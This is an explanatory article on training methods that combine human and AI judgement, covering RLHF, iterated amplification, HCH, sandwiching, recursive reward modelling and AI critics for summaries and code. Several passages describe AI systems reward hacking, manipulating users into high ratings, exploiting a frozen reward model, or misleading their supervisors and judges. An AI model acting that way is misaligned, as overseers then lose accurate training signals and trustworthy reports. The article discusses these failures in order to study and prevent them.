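# Training Loops That Combine Human and AI Judgement on Problems Beyond Human Ability

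## Tasks that people can neither do nor judge

Training loops that combine human and AI judgement train AI systems on tasks that people cannot perform well, or assess reliably, on their own. An AI model helps a person to produce an answer or a verdict. Developers train a stronger model on the result, and that model helps in the next round. These methods address the problem of scalable oversight, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe as supervising models in a way that stays effective after they reach roughly human-level performance.

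### Where a training signal comes from

To train a model on a task, developers need a training signal: labels, demonstrations, comparisons or rewards that distinguish better outputs from worse ones and guide the model's adjustment. The formal theory of machine learning usually takes this signal as given. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) points out that in practice developers have to obtain the signal, and that a wrong one can produce unintended and sometimes dangerous behaviour.

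*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where their training signal comes from. For some tasks, a program can compute the signal, for example by scoring a game of Go or checking whether a list of numbers is in order. For others, a person has to provide it, for example by labelling images, steering a robot by remote control or rating how well a car drives. The remaining tasks, such as setting economic policy, securing a large computer network or designing a transit system, are "beyond human scale". A single person cannot do these tasks well enough for an AI to copy, or understand enough of the situation to grade an AI's attempt.

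Developers commonly train models on human demonstrations and comparisons. In a demonstration, a person does the task and the model learns to imitate the result. In a comparison, a person picks the better of two outputs for the same request, which is often easier than producing a good output. Comparisons take time to collect, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It gives each output a score r. The chance that a person prefers output A to output B is usually modeled as 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), so equal scores give a 50% chance and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main model then produces many outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. This allows a limited number of human comparisons to guide training on far more outputs than people could read.

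An AI can score well in training without producing a good result. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI trained to maximise the satisfaction its users report. Reported satisfaction normally reflects real benefit, but hard optimisation can make the two diverge, and the AI may fake good results or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI scores well by exploiting errors in the training signal instead of doing the task. An aligned model pursues what its trainers intend, not merely what scores well. Bowman and colleagues use a narrower definition that an experimenter can test on a single task. They call a model misaligned if it performs poorly when simply asked to do the task, even though a modest amount of extra training or a few worked examples would show that it has most of the skills needed.

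### Degrees of difficulty

"Beyond human ability" covers several situations, and they leave a developer with very different material to train on.

People can often recognise a good result that they could not produce. Hardly anyone could control a simulated robot's joints to make it do a backflip, but most people can watch two clips and say which shows the better backflip. Ordinary RLHF handles such tasks because people can compare results reliably even when they cannot demonstrate the task themselves.

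People can judge some results only with help. Bowman and colleagues built a small version of this situation by giving people five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. A model with access to the whole story can find the relevant passages, but the reader has to decide when to believe the model. An engineer who asks a model for the largest risks in a hundred-page design document is in much the same position.

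People can also judge some decisions only from outcomes years later. Developers could in principle use the records of past transit systems to train an AI to predict which of two designs will serve a city better, but Christiano and colleagues note that each new data point would arrive with a ten-year delay. Developers instead use something they can measure sooner, such as a panel's opinion of the plan, which brings back the risk of reward hacking.

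Some questions have no agreed test. A transit plan may require today's residents to pay for benefits that mostly reach people decades from now, and no later measurement will settle how much of that is fair. Christiano and colleagues treat such value judgements as part of the task. Their scheme needs a person because the goal is defined only by how that person weighs one consideration against another. An AI that was more accurate about every fact would still need someone to supply those weights.

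### Proofs that a program can check

A task that no human expert can do may still have an excellent training signal. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the company's models had settled the local smoothing conjecture. The mathematician Christopher Sogge conjectured in 1991 that even very sharp focusing of waves can last only a short time. Yang Liang (杨亮, 2026) reports in Chinese for the news site DoNews that mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019 and that the models' proof covers every dimension. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a version in the proof-checking language Lean the next day.

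Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that it checks every step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Writing a formal proof used to take enormous effort. The one for the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. AI systems now write formal proofs too. Nobody had found a proof of local smoothing in 35 years, yet a program checks whether a proof of it is correct. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of signal algorithmic. A developer could reward a model for every proof that Lean accepts, without asking a mathematician to check any of it.

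People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how this can go wrong with Fermat's Last Theorem. Under the theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural-looking version in Lean leaves out the word "positive", which makes it false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well formed, but no proof of it would pass.

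A false formal statement can be noticed because every attempt to prove it fails. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is harder to catch, because its proof will pass. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that October. Xena counts 290 theorems among them that came with Lean code, and in around 38 of these cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI had not claimed that it did). Checking what a statement means can also take a lot of reading. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a recently machine-checked theorem, rests on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions.

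Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raise a further difficulty in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*: an AI can change the meaning of a written proof when translating it into Lean, so a successful check does not certify the written argument. They report such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. This is a reason not to rely on the written proof, but it does not undermine a formal theorem whose statement people have read and found correct. Checking the statement is far less work than finding the proof or even following it. People cannot check a transit plan this way, because no one can write down "a good transit system" in a form that a program could check.

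### The loop

The proposals combine human judgement with AI help to produce a training signal when no program can check the result. They share the same four steps.

1. The current model helps a person with a task. It may answer smaller questions, point out flaws in a proposed solution or argue for one side.
2. The person uses the help to give an answer or a verdict.
3. Developers train a model on many such answers or verdicts, either to reproduce them directly or to score well with a reward model that predicts them.
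4. The newly trained model becomes the helper, and the process starts again on harder tasks.

A person choosing alone between two transit designs would be guessing. With help from a model that estimates construction costs, looks for neighbourhoods that each design serves badly and lists what might break down, the person may choose better than either could alone. Researchers call this improvement "amplification". "Distillation" trains a model to reproduce directly what the slower pair produces. A round of amplification and distillation makes progress only if the help adds more than the training loses.

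OpenAI compares its version of the loop with the method behind AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go. AlphaGo Zero also uses a slow process, a search through possible moves, to produce better play than the current model, and the model learns to match it. But in Go, the final score of each game helps correct errors in the process. The loops for transit plans and economic policy have no such external score, so nothing automatically corrects a mistake that the person and the model make together.

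This makes the kind of mistake important. Suppose a judge, meaning the person or model whose verdict becomes the training signal, picks the better of two answers 80% of the time and errs at random. The majority verdict of eleven such judges, working independently, is right about 99% of the time because random errors mostly cancel. Now suppose that on one kind of question the wrong answer sounds more convincing, so each judge picks the right one only 40% of the time. The majority of eleven is then right on about 25% of those questions, so collecting more verdicts makes the signal worse.

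Optimisation makes consistent errors more harmful. A model can gain little from random errors in judgement, because they favour no particular kind of output, but training can reinforce whatever a consistent error favours. If judges regularly mistake a confident tone for accuracy, the model is rewarded for sounding confident and will do so more often, whether or not the content improves. In a loop, the same model then advises the judges in the next round, in the same confident tone. Random errors also cause problems. Averaging them out takes more verdicts, and a reward model trained on too few verdicts can turn them into consistent errors, which the model being trained can exploit like any others.

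### Testing the loop with sandwiching

On a task that nobody can check, a shared and consistent error would go unnoticed. Researchers can look for such errors on tasks that experts can check, provided they keep the experts out of the loop until the end. This design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. As Bowman and colleagues describe it, the non-experts understand the task and want it done properly, but lack the knowledge to do it or to supervise it unaided. The model has most of that knowledge but does not use it reliably. The experts could supervise the task themselves.

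Their example is medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with a great deal that is outdated, debunked or made up on social media. A group without medical training tries to get only sound advice out of it, and can't consult clinicians or medical textbooks. They might ask the same question in many different ways and keep only the answers that stay the same and come with sensible evidence. Once the group is satisfied, clinicians examine the model's behaviour and compare it with that of a model they have supervised themselves.

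The non-experts work in an inner loop, trying repeatedly until they believe they have succeeded. In an outer loop, the researchers use the experts' findings to revise the method, then run the exercise again. They want a method that lets non-experts succeed at the first attempt, on many tasks and with increasingly capable models, so that people might rely on it where no expert is available to correct them.

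Bowman and colleagues relaxed this design in their first experiment. Participants could talk with the model but not retrain it, and answer keys to multiple-choice questions replaced the experts. The experiment therefore tests only the first half of the loop, in which the model helps people reach verdicts, and not what happens when a new model learns from those verdicts. Even in the full design, the experts' final check will miss any error they share with the non-experts. Success on tasks that experts can judge is also only indirect evidence about tasks that no one can judge, especially if future models, unlike the one tested, try to mislead their supervisors.

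### Where researchers disagree

In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard question into smaller ones and gives those to copies of the model. Other methods leave the question whole and give the judge an AI critic that points out flaws, or have two models debate each other. A third group relies much less on human judgement, training strong models on labels from a weaker source or using an AI judge to supply the rewards. Critics doubt that any of these methods keeps a model aligned, because a capable model may learn to satisfy its judge or acquire aims that its judge never sees.

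Much of the disagreement is about four questions. The first is how many hard problems can be split into parts that people can judge, as amplification requires. The second, which applies to every method that keeps a person in the loop, is what that person adds once the AI is the more accurate judge. The third is whether judges stay accurate when training rewards a model for convincing them, since critics and debaters are useful only if they do. The fourth is whether training the next model, even on correct verdicts, teaches it the judgement people intended or how to win their approval.

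## Iterated amplification: a person directing copies of the model

In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into smaller ones, gives those to copies of the current model and combines their answers into a reply. The next model learns to give that reply directly. Christiano and colleagues proposed the method while at OpenAI. The person doesn't need to know the answer or even to organise the work efficiently.

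### Why a small advantage is enough

The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies of a model can do better than one copy alone. Even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the model can still learn from their combined answers, and the person starts the next round with more capable copies. Suppose, for illustration, that a single number could measure ability, that coordination multiplies it by 1.10, and that training the next model loses 4% of the result. Each round then multiplies ability by 1.056, so it doubles after 13 rounds. If training lost 10%, each round would leave the model slightly worse than before.

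Christiano and colleagues point to human organisations, which often do far better than any of their members could alone. They expect copies of a model to be easier to coordinate than people. The copies can work one after another on tasks whose steps must follow in order. Developers train them only to answer the question in front of them, so the person directing them has no office politics or conflicting ambitions to manage. The analogy is weaker in that copies of one model have the same gaps in their knowledge, so they can't fill those gaps for one another as colleagues can.

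The person must still be able to break the task into parts and to do the smallest parts. In OpenAI's example, the task is to defend a collection of servers and routers. The person would break this into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. One of the smallest parts is deciding whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious.

Supporters also value the method because the model learns its goal together with its skill. It learns what counts as a good answer from how the person combines the smaller answers, without anyone writing the goal down. The usual alternative is to write a reward function and train a capable model to maximise it, even where the function is flawed.

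Developers can also avoid writing the goal down by using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. To use it on tasks beyond human ability, though, they would need a model of human thinking good enough to predict what people would want if they could think further. Christiano and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't show which model is right, because nobody observes a person's true preferences. In iterated amplification, developers instead give the person actual help and record what the person then decides.

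### The algorithm

The algorithm of 2018 has a person H and a model X. Amplify^H(X) is the team made up of H and several copies of X. To answer a question Q, H asks a first subquestion Q₁ and reads X's answer A₁, then asks the next, up to a fixed number k. H then writes the final answer A. Because H's time is scarce, a second model, H', learns to imitate H's part. Four processes run in parallel:

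1. Draw a question Q from a chosen range of questions D, let H answer it with X's help, and store the whole transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
2. Train H' on the transcripts to predict H's decisions: which subquestion to ask next and which final answer to give.
3. Draw many more questions from D, let H' and X answer them without the person, and store each question with its answer as a pair (Q, A).
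4. Train X on these pairs, so that it gives A directly when it receives Q.

H' only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which takes much less data than learning to solve the whole task. It has to keep learning throughout training, because X's answers change and H responds differently to a useful answer than to gibberish.

At the start X answers at random, so Amplify^H(X) is no better than H working alone. X first learns to copy the answers H can give without help. H can then rely on X for those and answer slightly harder questions, which X learns in turn. As both improve, Amplify^H(X) stays slightly better than X. When training ends, the developers discard the tree of subquestions and keep only X, which may reach its answers in a completely different way. This makes X faster, since splitting a problem into independent parts is often inefficient. It also means nobody can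 learn how X works by reading the transcripts.

Iterated amplification most closely resembles expert iteration, the method behind AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. The rules of the game define winning for those systems, whereas in iterated amplification only H's way of splitting and combining questions defines a right answer. If H combines answers badly, X learns to answer badly.

### The thirteenth power of a permutation

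One of the test problems in the 2018 paper is small enough to work through by hand. A permutation σ sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two sent to the same item. For example, on the numbers 1 to 8, σ could send 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 5, 5 to 3, 3 to 6 and 6 back to 1. The problem is to find σ¹³(1), the number reached by starting at 1 and applying σ 13 times.

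H can look up any single step and always gets the true answer. For anything more, H uses a halving rule:

- For an even power, σ²ⁿ(x) = σⁿ(σⁿ(x)).
- For an odd power, σ²ⁿ⁺¹(x) = σ(σⁿ(σⁿ(x))), which adds one single step at the end.

The rule takes 13 to 6, 6 to 3 and 3 to 1. Training works back up in the other direction.

| Round | What H does | Powers that X learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up three single steps, from 1 to 4 to 7 to 2. So σ³(1) = 2. | 2 and 3 |
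| 2 | Asks X for σ³(1) and gets 2, then asks for σ³(2) and gets 3. So σ⁶(1) = 3. | 4 to 7 |
| 3 | Asks X for σ⁶(1) and gets 3, asks for σ⁶(3) and gets 8, then looks up σ(8) and gets 5. So σ¹³(1) = 5. | 8 to 15 |

A fourth round would cover powers 16 to 31, and a fifth would cover 32 to 63, the largest in the experiment. X receives a new random permutation of up to 64 items each time, so it has to learn a general skill rather than one set of answers.

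The halving rule by itself saves no work. If H traced every half down to single steps, finding σ¹³(1) would take 2 × 2 × 3 + 1 = 13 lookups, as many as simply following the arrows. The saving comes from distillation. Once X can answer questions about sixth powers directly, H needs only two questions and one lookup to find σ¹³(1). The 63rd power also takes two questions and one lookup, once X can answer questions about 31st powers.

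In the actual training, X was trained on questions about all powers mixed together, not in separate rounds, and it mastered the low powers first. At each level, X was slightly less accurate than the team it was imitating. The team was slightly less accurate than X was one level down, because it needed several right answers from X at once. This is one way errors can build up over many levels.

### Where value judgements enter

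Choosing between two transit designs requires H to decide what matters, which the permutation problem never does. Christiano and colleagues sketch how H might make the choice. H could ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what might go wrong with each. The question of usefulness splits into further questions, such as which groups of riders a design serves badly, how many passengers can get through its bottlenecks and how often it will break down. To estimate construction costs, a copy of X could look for comparable projects and work out how this one differs.

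Most of these questions have factual answers, but on cost, H also has to decide how to weigh money spent now against money spent later. Suppose design A costs $1 billion more than design B today and saves $3 billion in 40 years' time. If H discounts the future at 2% a year, the saving is worth about $1.36 billion today, and A is better. At 4% it is worth about $0.62 billion, and B is better. Copies of X can find out what interest rate the city pays on its debt, but H still has to judge how much the interests of future residents should count.

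If H reasons this way about many plans, always with a rate near 2%, X's answers will come to reflect that rate even though H never states it as a goal. They will also reflect H's oversights. If H regularly forgets maintenance costs, X cannot learn from the pairs (Q, A) whether this is an oversight or a deliberate preference for designs that are cheap to build. H could reduce such oversights by asking a copy of X what the comparison leaves out. Christiano and colleagues expect X eventually to help with the weighing too, and H would then be judging with help from a model that has learned H's earlier judgements.

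### Results on five small problems

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five problems with known solutions so that they could check X's answers. In each problem, X received a set of facts, such as a list of links in a network, and answered questions about them. A short program took the place of H.

| Problem | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
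| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after many steps? | Asks about half the steps, twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of others? | Looks up the definition, then asks for the values of the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all entries matching a pattern add up to? | Fills the first gap in the pattern with 0, then with 1, and adds the two sums | 10,000 |
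| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing this point? | Asks for a point on the way to the labelled one, then for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many links lead from one point to another? | Asks for the first stop, then for the distance from there, and adds 1 | 24,000 |

X did almost as well as models trained on the correct answers to the same questions, without seeing those answers itself, and needed at most modestly more training steps. Those models learned from tens of millions of correct examples, while the program that stood in for H made between 6,000 and 24,000 decisions per problem. At one minute each, a person would need 400 hours to make 24,000 decisions and more than 160,000 hours to provide ten million labels.

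The method used about twice as much computation per question. Producing one pair (Q, A) requires running both H' and X between 3 and 10 times. X then trains on the pair about ten times, so producing the pair takes roughly as much computation as learning from it.

These results show that training can stay stable when the model's own answers help to make its targets, even though X begins with random answers. But the set-up removed most of the ways a person could make mistakes. The program always split questions by a sound rule, and every single-step lookup returned the truth, so if X learned the easy questions correctly, the targets for the harder ones were also correct. A person splitting questions about a transit plan would have no such rule to follow. OpenAI left people out of the first experiments to avoid complications, and planned to include them later.

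The experiments made two other simplifications. First, X learned by imitating the team's answers. Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important uses would instead involve training a reward model on those answers and having X maximise its scores, which makes reward hacking possible. Second, the initial range of questions already included every subquestion X would need.

### Humans consulting HCH

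As training goes on, X imitates H working with helpers that learned by imitating H working with earlier helpers. Paul Christiano calls the ideal version of this arrangement HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a man named Hugh who has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would answer it using the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. If each copy asks three others and the questions pass down through ten levels, 88,573 Hughs contribute to one answer.

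When Christiano wrote the post in 2016, he considered HCH the best way to precisely specify a person's enlightened judgement. A real system can only approximate HCH, by predicting what Hugh would say after consulting other such predictions. Christiano didn't know whether such a system would be as capable as the learning algorithm behind it, and guessed that one built purely on prediction probably would not be. He also saw a tension between capability and safety. A more guarded Hugh uses less of what his helpers offer, which makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect his interests.

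A commenter on Christiano's post, cousin_it, objected that many different machines might fit the definition, some of them strange. Suppose Hugh passes any question that baffles him to the machine and repeats its reply. A machine that answers "yes" to all such questions fits the definition, and so does one that answers "no". Limiting the number of levels removes the ambiguity, because the copies at the bottom have to answer by themselves. The halving rule also avoids it, since every subquestion is about a smaller power.

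The program for shortest paths does not avoid it so easily, because the program begins by querying X for the same thing it is trying to find, the first stop on the way from x to y. It can still make progress because it adds information from outside. It gets a second candidate, sometimes from X and sometimes by picking a random neighbour of x, checks that both candidates are neighbours of x, and keeps the one that is closer to y according to X. A person who sends a question back to the model unchanged would also need some independent way to improve on the reply.

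### What has to hold

X can come close to this ideal only if people can split questions usefully, down to ones they can answer alone. The 2018 experiments assumed this was possible, and OpenAI later tried it with people on one kind of task, summarising whole books. Problems that need one long, connected train of thought may not divide as well.

The training questions also have to cover the subquestions H will ask, even those nobody cares about for their own sake. If the developers had trained X only on powers from 32 to 63, X would have given a useless answer when H asked for a 20th power to work out the 40th. They avoided this by dividing the powers into five bands (2 to 3, 4 to 7 and so on) and drawing equally from each. Nobody can list the subquestions for a transit plan in advance, so the developers would have to start with the questions people care about and keep adding the subquestions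 H asks.

Distillation also has to be faithful, meaning that X must learn to give the answers that H and the copies would give together, including on questions that never came up in training. X could match those answers closely on the training questions and still behave very differently on others. Some critics, including the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, doubt that a large system built from nearly faithful copies of a well-meaning person would itself be well-meaning.

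### Systems built since

Researchers have since built several parts of the loop, mostly with a model in H's place. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) give a model a long text as a variable in a programming environment instead of in its prompt. The model writes code that cuts the text into pieces, calls a model on each piece and combines the results. On a test that requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a dataset, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on its own, 58.0 when it could call a smaller model on the pieces, and 76.0 when those calls could make further calls, three levels deep.

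Some of this gain comes from the programming environment rather than from splitting the problem. GPT-5 scored 43.9 on the same test when it had the environment but could not call another model. The benefit of splitting is clearer on a test where the answer depends on almost every line of a long text. There, GPT-5 scored 44.0 on its own, 36.0 with the environment but no calls, and 56.0 with the environment and one level of calls.

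Deeper splitting did not always help. On questions about large bodies of code, the score rose from 58.0 without calls to 66.0 with two levels, then fell back to 58.0 with three. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the core experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, badly formatted output and long delays. In a version with people, H would have to judge when another subquestion is worth asking.

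Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 transcripts of this kind of work, which improved its scores by a median of 28%. This differs from iterated amplification in two ways. The transcripts came from a much larger model rather than from the small model working with help. The small model also learned to split problems well, which is what H' does, while X is supposed to learn to answer problems without splitting them.

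*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines its model as one that can split problems. The model writes a marker to open a call, and a new copy works on the subproblem in a separate context and returns only its answer. Similarly, H in the 2018 algorithm reads X's answers but not the work behind them.

In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether several copies can beat one. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, made eight separate attempts at each of 500 software engineering tasks. AI critics rejected attempts that looked wrong, and an AI judge compared the rest in pairs and selected the one with the most wins. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks and the selected attempt solved 76.4%, as measured by hidden tests. At least one of the eight attempts was correct for 79.0% of the tasks, so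 selection achieved 9.4 of the possible 12 percentage points of improvement.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues separate coverage, which means that at least one attempt is correct, from identifiability, which means that some evidence distinguishes the correct attempt from the others. More attempts improve only coverage. For example, if one of ten buttons sets off an alarm and a model suggests buttons at random, nine in ten suggestions are safe, but a person can't tell from any number of suggestions which button to avoid.

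Weak evidence can be enough if the judge's errors are independent. If a judge picks the better of two attempts with probability ½ + d, the majority of r independent votes is wrong with probability at most e^(−2rd²). For a judge that is right 60% of the time (d = 0.1), 201 votes bring the probability of error below 2%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues also found cases in which selecting with a judge that leaned towards wrong answers was worse than not selecting at all. In their separate test with attempts by another model, Qwen3.6-27B, giving the judge access to the surrounding code raised the share of the possible gain that it captured from 24% to 40%.

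Going from 8 attempts to 16 raised the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt only from 79.0% to 79.2%. Of the tasks the system failed, 89% had no correct attempt among the eight. The experiment involved no retraining, but these figures suggest a limit on what retraining could gain from selection alone. A model trained on the selected attempts might learn to solve on the first attempt what it now solves in one attempt out of eight. To improve beyond that, the loop needs better attempts, which in iterated amplification come from having a person split a task into parts the model can manage.

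The company Deep Cogito says it trains its models with the full method. *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) announced five open models trained with "iterated distillation and amplification", another name for iterated amplification, and described it as iterative self-improvement. *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) explains that the next version absorbs its own reasoning process, so that it doesn't simply have to search for longer when answering. This account attributes the amplification to longer reasoning and doesn't mention a person who splits questions. Outsiders can't check the details; the European Open Source AI Index lists neither training code nor a peer-reviewed paper for version 2.1.

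Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers what would happen if laboratories did this on a large scale, spending much more computation on reasoning during training. It raises the possibility of a form of recursive self-improvement through iterated distillation and amplification. With no person involved, such a loop would keep the part of the 2018 proposal that makes models more capable but lose the part meant to teach them what people want.

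*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using in production any scalable oversight protocol, the family of methods that includes iterated amplification. Christiano himself now thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, according to an interview published in November (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). He hopes AI systems will work out a solution themselves as they rapidly become more capable.

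## Assisted evaluation: people judging with AI critics

In assisted evaluation, a model attempts the whole task, other models help a person judge the attempt, and the person's verdict becomes the training signal. This is less demanding for people than iterated amplification, which needs someone who can split a question and put the answers back together.

### Why judging may be enough

The approach assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states this assumption explicitly. One of its examples is finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once. With 20 points there are about 60 quadrillion possible orders, and the known methods can take exponentially long in the worst case. A person can check a proposed trip just by following its 20 links.

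Errors in code are also often easier to confirm than to find. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's version tests whether the file's path starts with "/safedir", so it also accepts files in a neighbouring folder called "/safedir-old". A reviewer could easily miss this flaw, but can confirm it in seconds once a critic points to the line and explains the problem. People can therefore use a critic that is sometimes wrong, as long as they can tell its good points from its bad ones.

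A person who only judges also doesn't need to know which steps lead to a good result. The model can find methods its judges would never have thought of, which is hard for a model that learns by imitating them. And because people still give the verdict, they also make the value judgements.

Judging an answer can be harder than producing it. If the question is whether a bridge will hold, a model can answer "yes" without doing any analysis, but the judge has to do the whole analysis to know whether that is right. Leike and colleagues suggest also asking for an explanation, since explanations are usually easier to judge than to write. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) describe a harder case. To judge a plan for dealing with climate change, people may need answers to complex economic questions, and those may depend in turn on predictions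 about the climate, in which case no part of the evaluation is simpler than the original task.

### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues propose to repeat ordinary reward modelling on harder and harder tasks, each time using the models from earlier rounds as helpers:

1. People judge a simple task without help. Developers train a reward model on their judgements and use its scores to train a first model, A₁.
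2. A₁ helps people to judge a harder task. Developers train a new reward model on these assisted judgements and use it to train A₂.
3. A₂ helps people to judge a still harder task, and so on.

The helper's job has to be simpler than the job it helps people judge. To judge a fantasy novel, for example, people could use helpers that summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, though few could write the novel.

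Suppose a model has written two versions of a 4,000-line change that moves an online shop's payments to a new database, and an engineer has to choose between them. Reading both closely would take days, so the engineer gives parts of the evaluation to helpers.

| Helper's subtask | What the engineer receives | How the engineer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the change with the request | Anything requested that the code doesn't do | Read the request and the relevant lines |
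| Trace which other programs use the changed code | A list of programs that would break | Open one or two of them |
| Write and run tests | An input that makes the code fail | Run the code on that input |
| Look for security holes | A vulnerable line and a way to attack it | Try the attack |
| Summarise the design | A page of explanation | Compare a few passages with the code |

Engineers can judge each of these smaller pieces of work, so developers can train the helpers with ordinary RLHF. The engineer still has to weigh the findings, since one version might be slower while the other might lose an order if the power fails. Developers collect many such choices, train a reward model to predict them, and train the code-writing model to score well on the reward model. In the next round, the code-writing model could help people judge the design of the whole payment system.

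Leike and colleagues also describe the gain in logical terms. An unaided person can supervise problems of the form ∃x φ(x), meaning that some solution x passes a check φ that the person can carry out. With a helper, the form becomes ∃x ∀y φ(x, y). For code, this could mean that some program x works on every input y. The model proposes x, the helper looks for an input on which x fails, and the person only has to check that one case. Each further level of helpers adds another "there is" or "for every". But in practice, a helper that finds no failing input may have missed one.

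The division of the evaluation also has to be complete. None of the helpers in the table measures speed, so training would not reward fast code, and the model might sacrifice speed to raise its score. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose how to divide the evaluation and another look for what the proposal omits. They leave open whether the mistakes of one round's helpers would lead to larger mistakes in the next. If developers could keep those errors within bounds, an argument like mathematical induction would apply: A₁ is aligned, and each aligned helper makes it possible to train an aligned successor. With each round, the person leaves more of the details of the evaluation to models.

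Leike and colleagues regard their method as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation. This exposes it to reward hacking, which they say may be its greatest weakness. In an earlier experiment on an Atari game, researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new player against it. The player's score from the reward model kept rising while its actual score in the game collapsed. People therefore have to keep judging throughout training, so that the reward model can learn about each new way of exploiting it.

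### Critics for summaries

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested whether critics help people. Their labellers wrote more than 6,000 questions about short stories, encyclopedia entries and news articles (for example, a request to describe a story's setting) and answered each with a short summary. The researchers trained a single model both to write these summaries and to criticise them, so any information it had about an error when writing should also be available to it when criticising.

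In the main experiment, labellers looked for flaws in summaries of longer texts. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those who saw critiques reported about 50% more flaws. They found flaws in 78% of the summaries written by the model, compared with 54% for those who worked alone, and gave these summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but some were more serious.

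To check whether the labellers had simply accepted bad critiques, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries and hide a flaw in each, then asked these writers whether other labellers had found it. Labellers with AI help found the flaw 45% of the time, against 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the critiques from assisted labellers valid, and 73% of those from unassisted ones, so the extra critiques were about as good as the rest.

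Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though people found those summaries harder to fault. The best model's critiques were still much less helpful than human ones. The task was fairly easy, taking people about ten minutes at most, so the results provide little evidence about work that people cannot judge alone. The critic had also learned only by imitating human critiques. A critic rewarded in training for persuading its judge might produce misleading critiques that no labeller would have written.

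### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't describe

A critic can only help with the flaws it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues compared this ability with the model's ability to tell good answers from bad ones. They had the model write two answers to a question and picked the better one in two ways:

- by the model's own estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw
- by the model's critiques, with a person judging how serious each criticised flaw was.

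If the first way picks better answers, the model has information about their quality that its critiques leave out. The first way did better on summaries and a type of logic puzzle, while the critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same size as the models grew.

Such a gap can appear even when the model isn't withholding anything. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it may associate a labeller's writing style with frequent mistakes, without identifying any particular mistake. It may also detect a real problem that it cannot explain. In either case, a person who receives no serious criticism can't conclude that the model has found nothing wrong. Developers could also show people the model's estimate, but a bare warning that an answer is 80% likely to be flawed gives them nothing to check.

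### Critics for code

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used RLHF to train a critic called CriticGPT on code that ChatGPT had written for real requests. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also had to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the same code, and could easily tell which ones had caught the bug because they knew where it was. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings, and trained CriticGPT to score well with it.

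The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did, and contractors who didn't know the source preferred its critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. The advantage was smaller on ChatGPT's own errors, where McAleese and colleagues report that contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. However, OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives the same figure for a comparison with ChatGPT's critiques.

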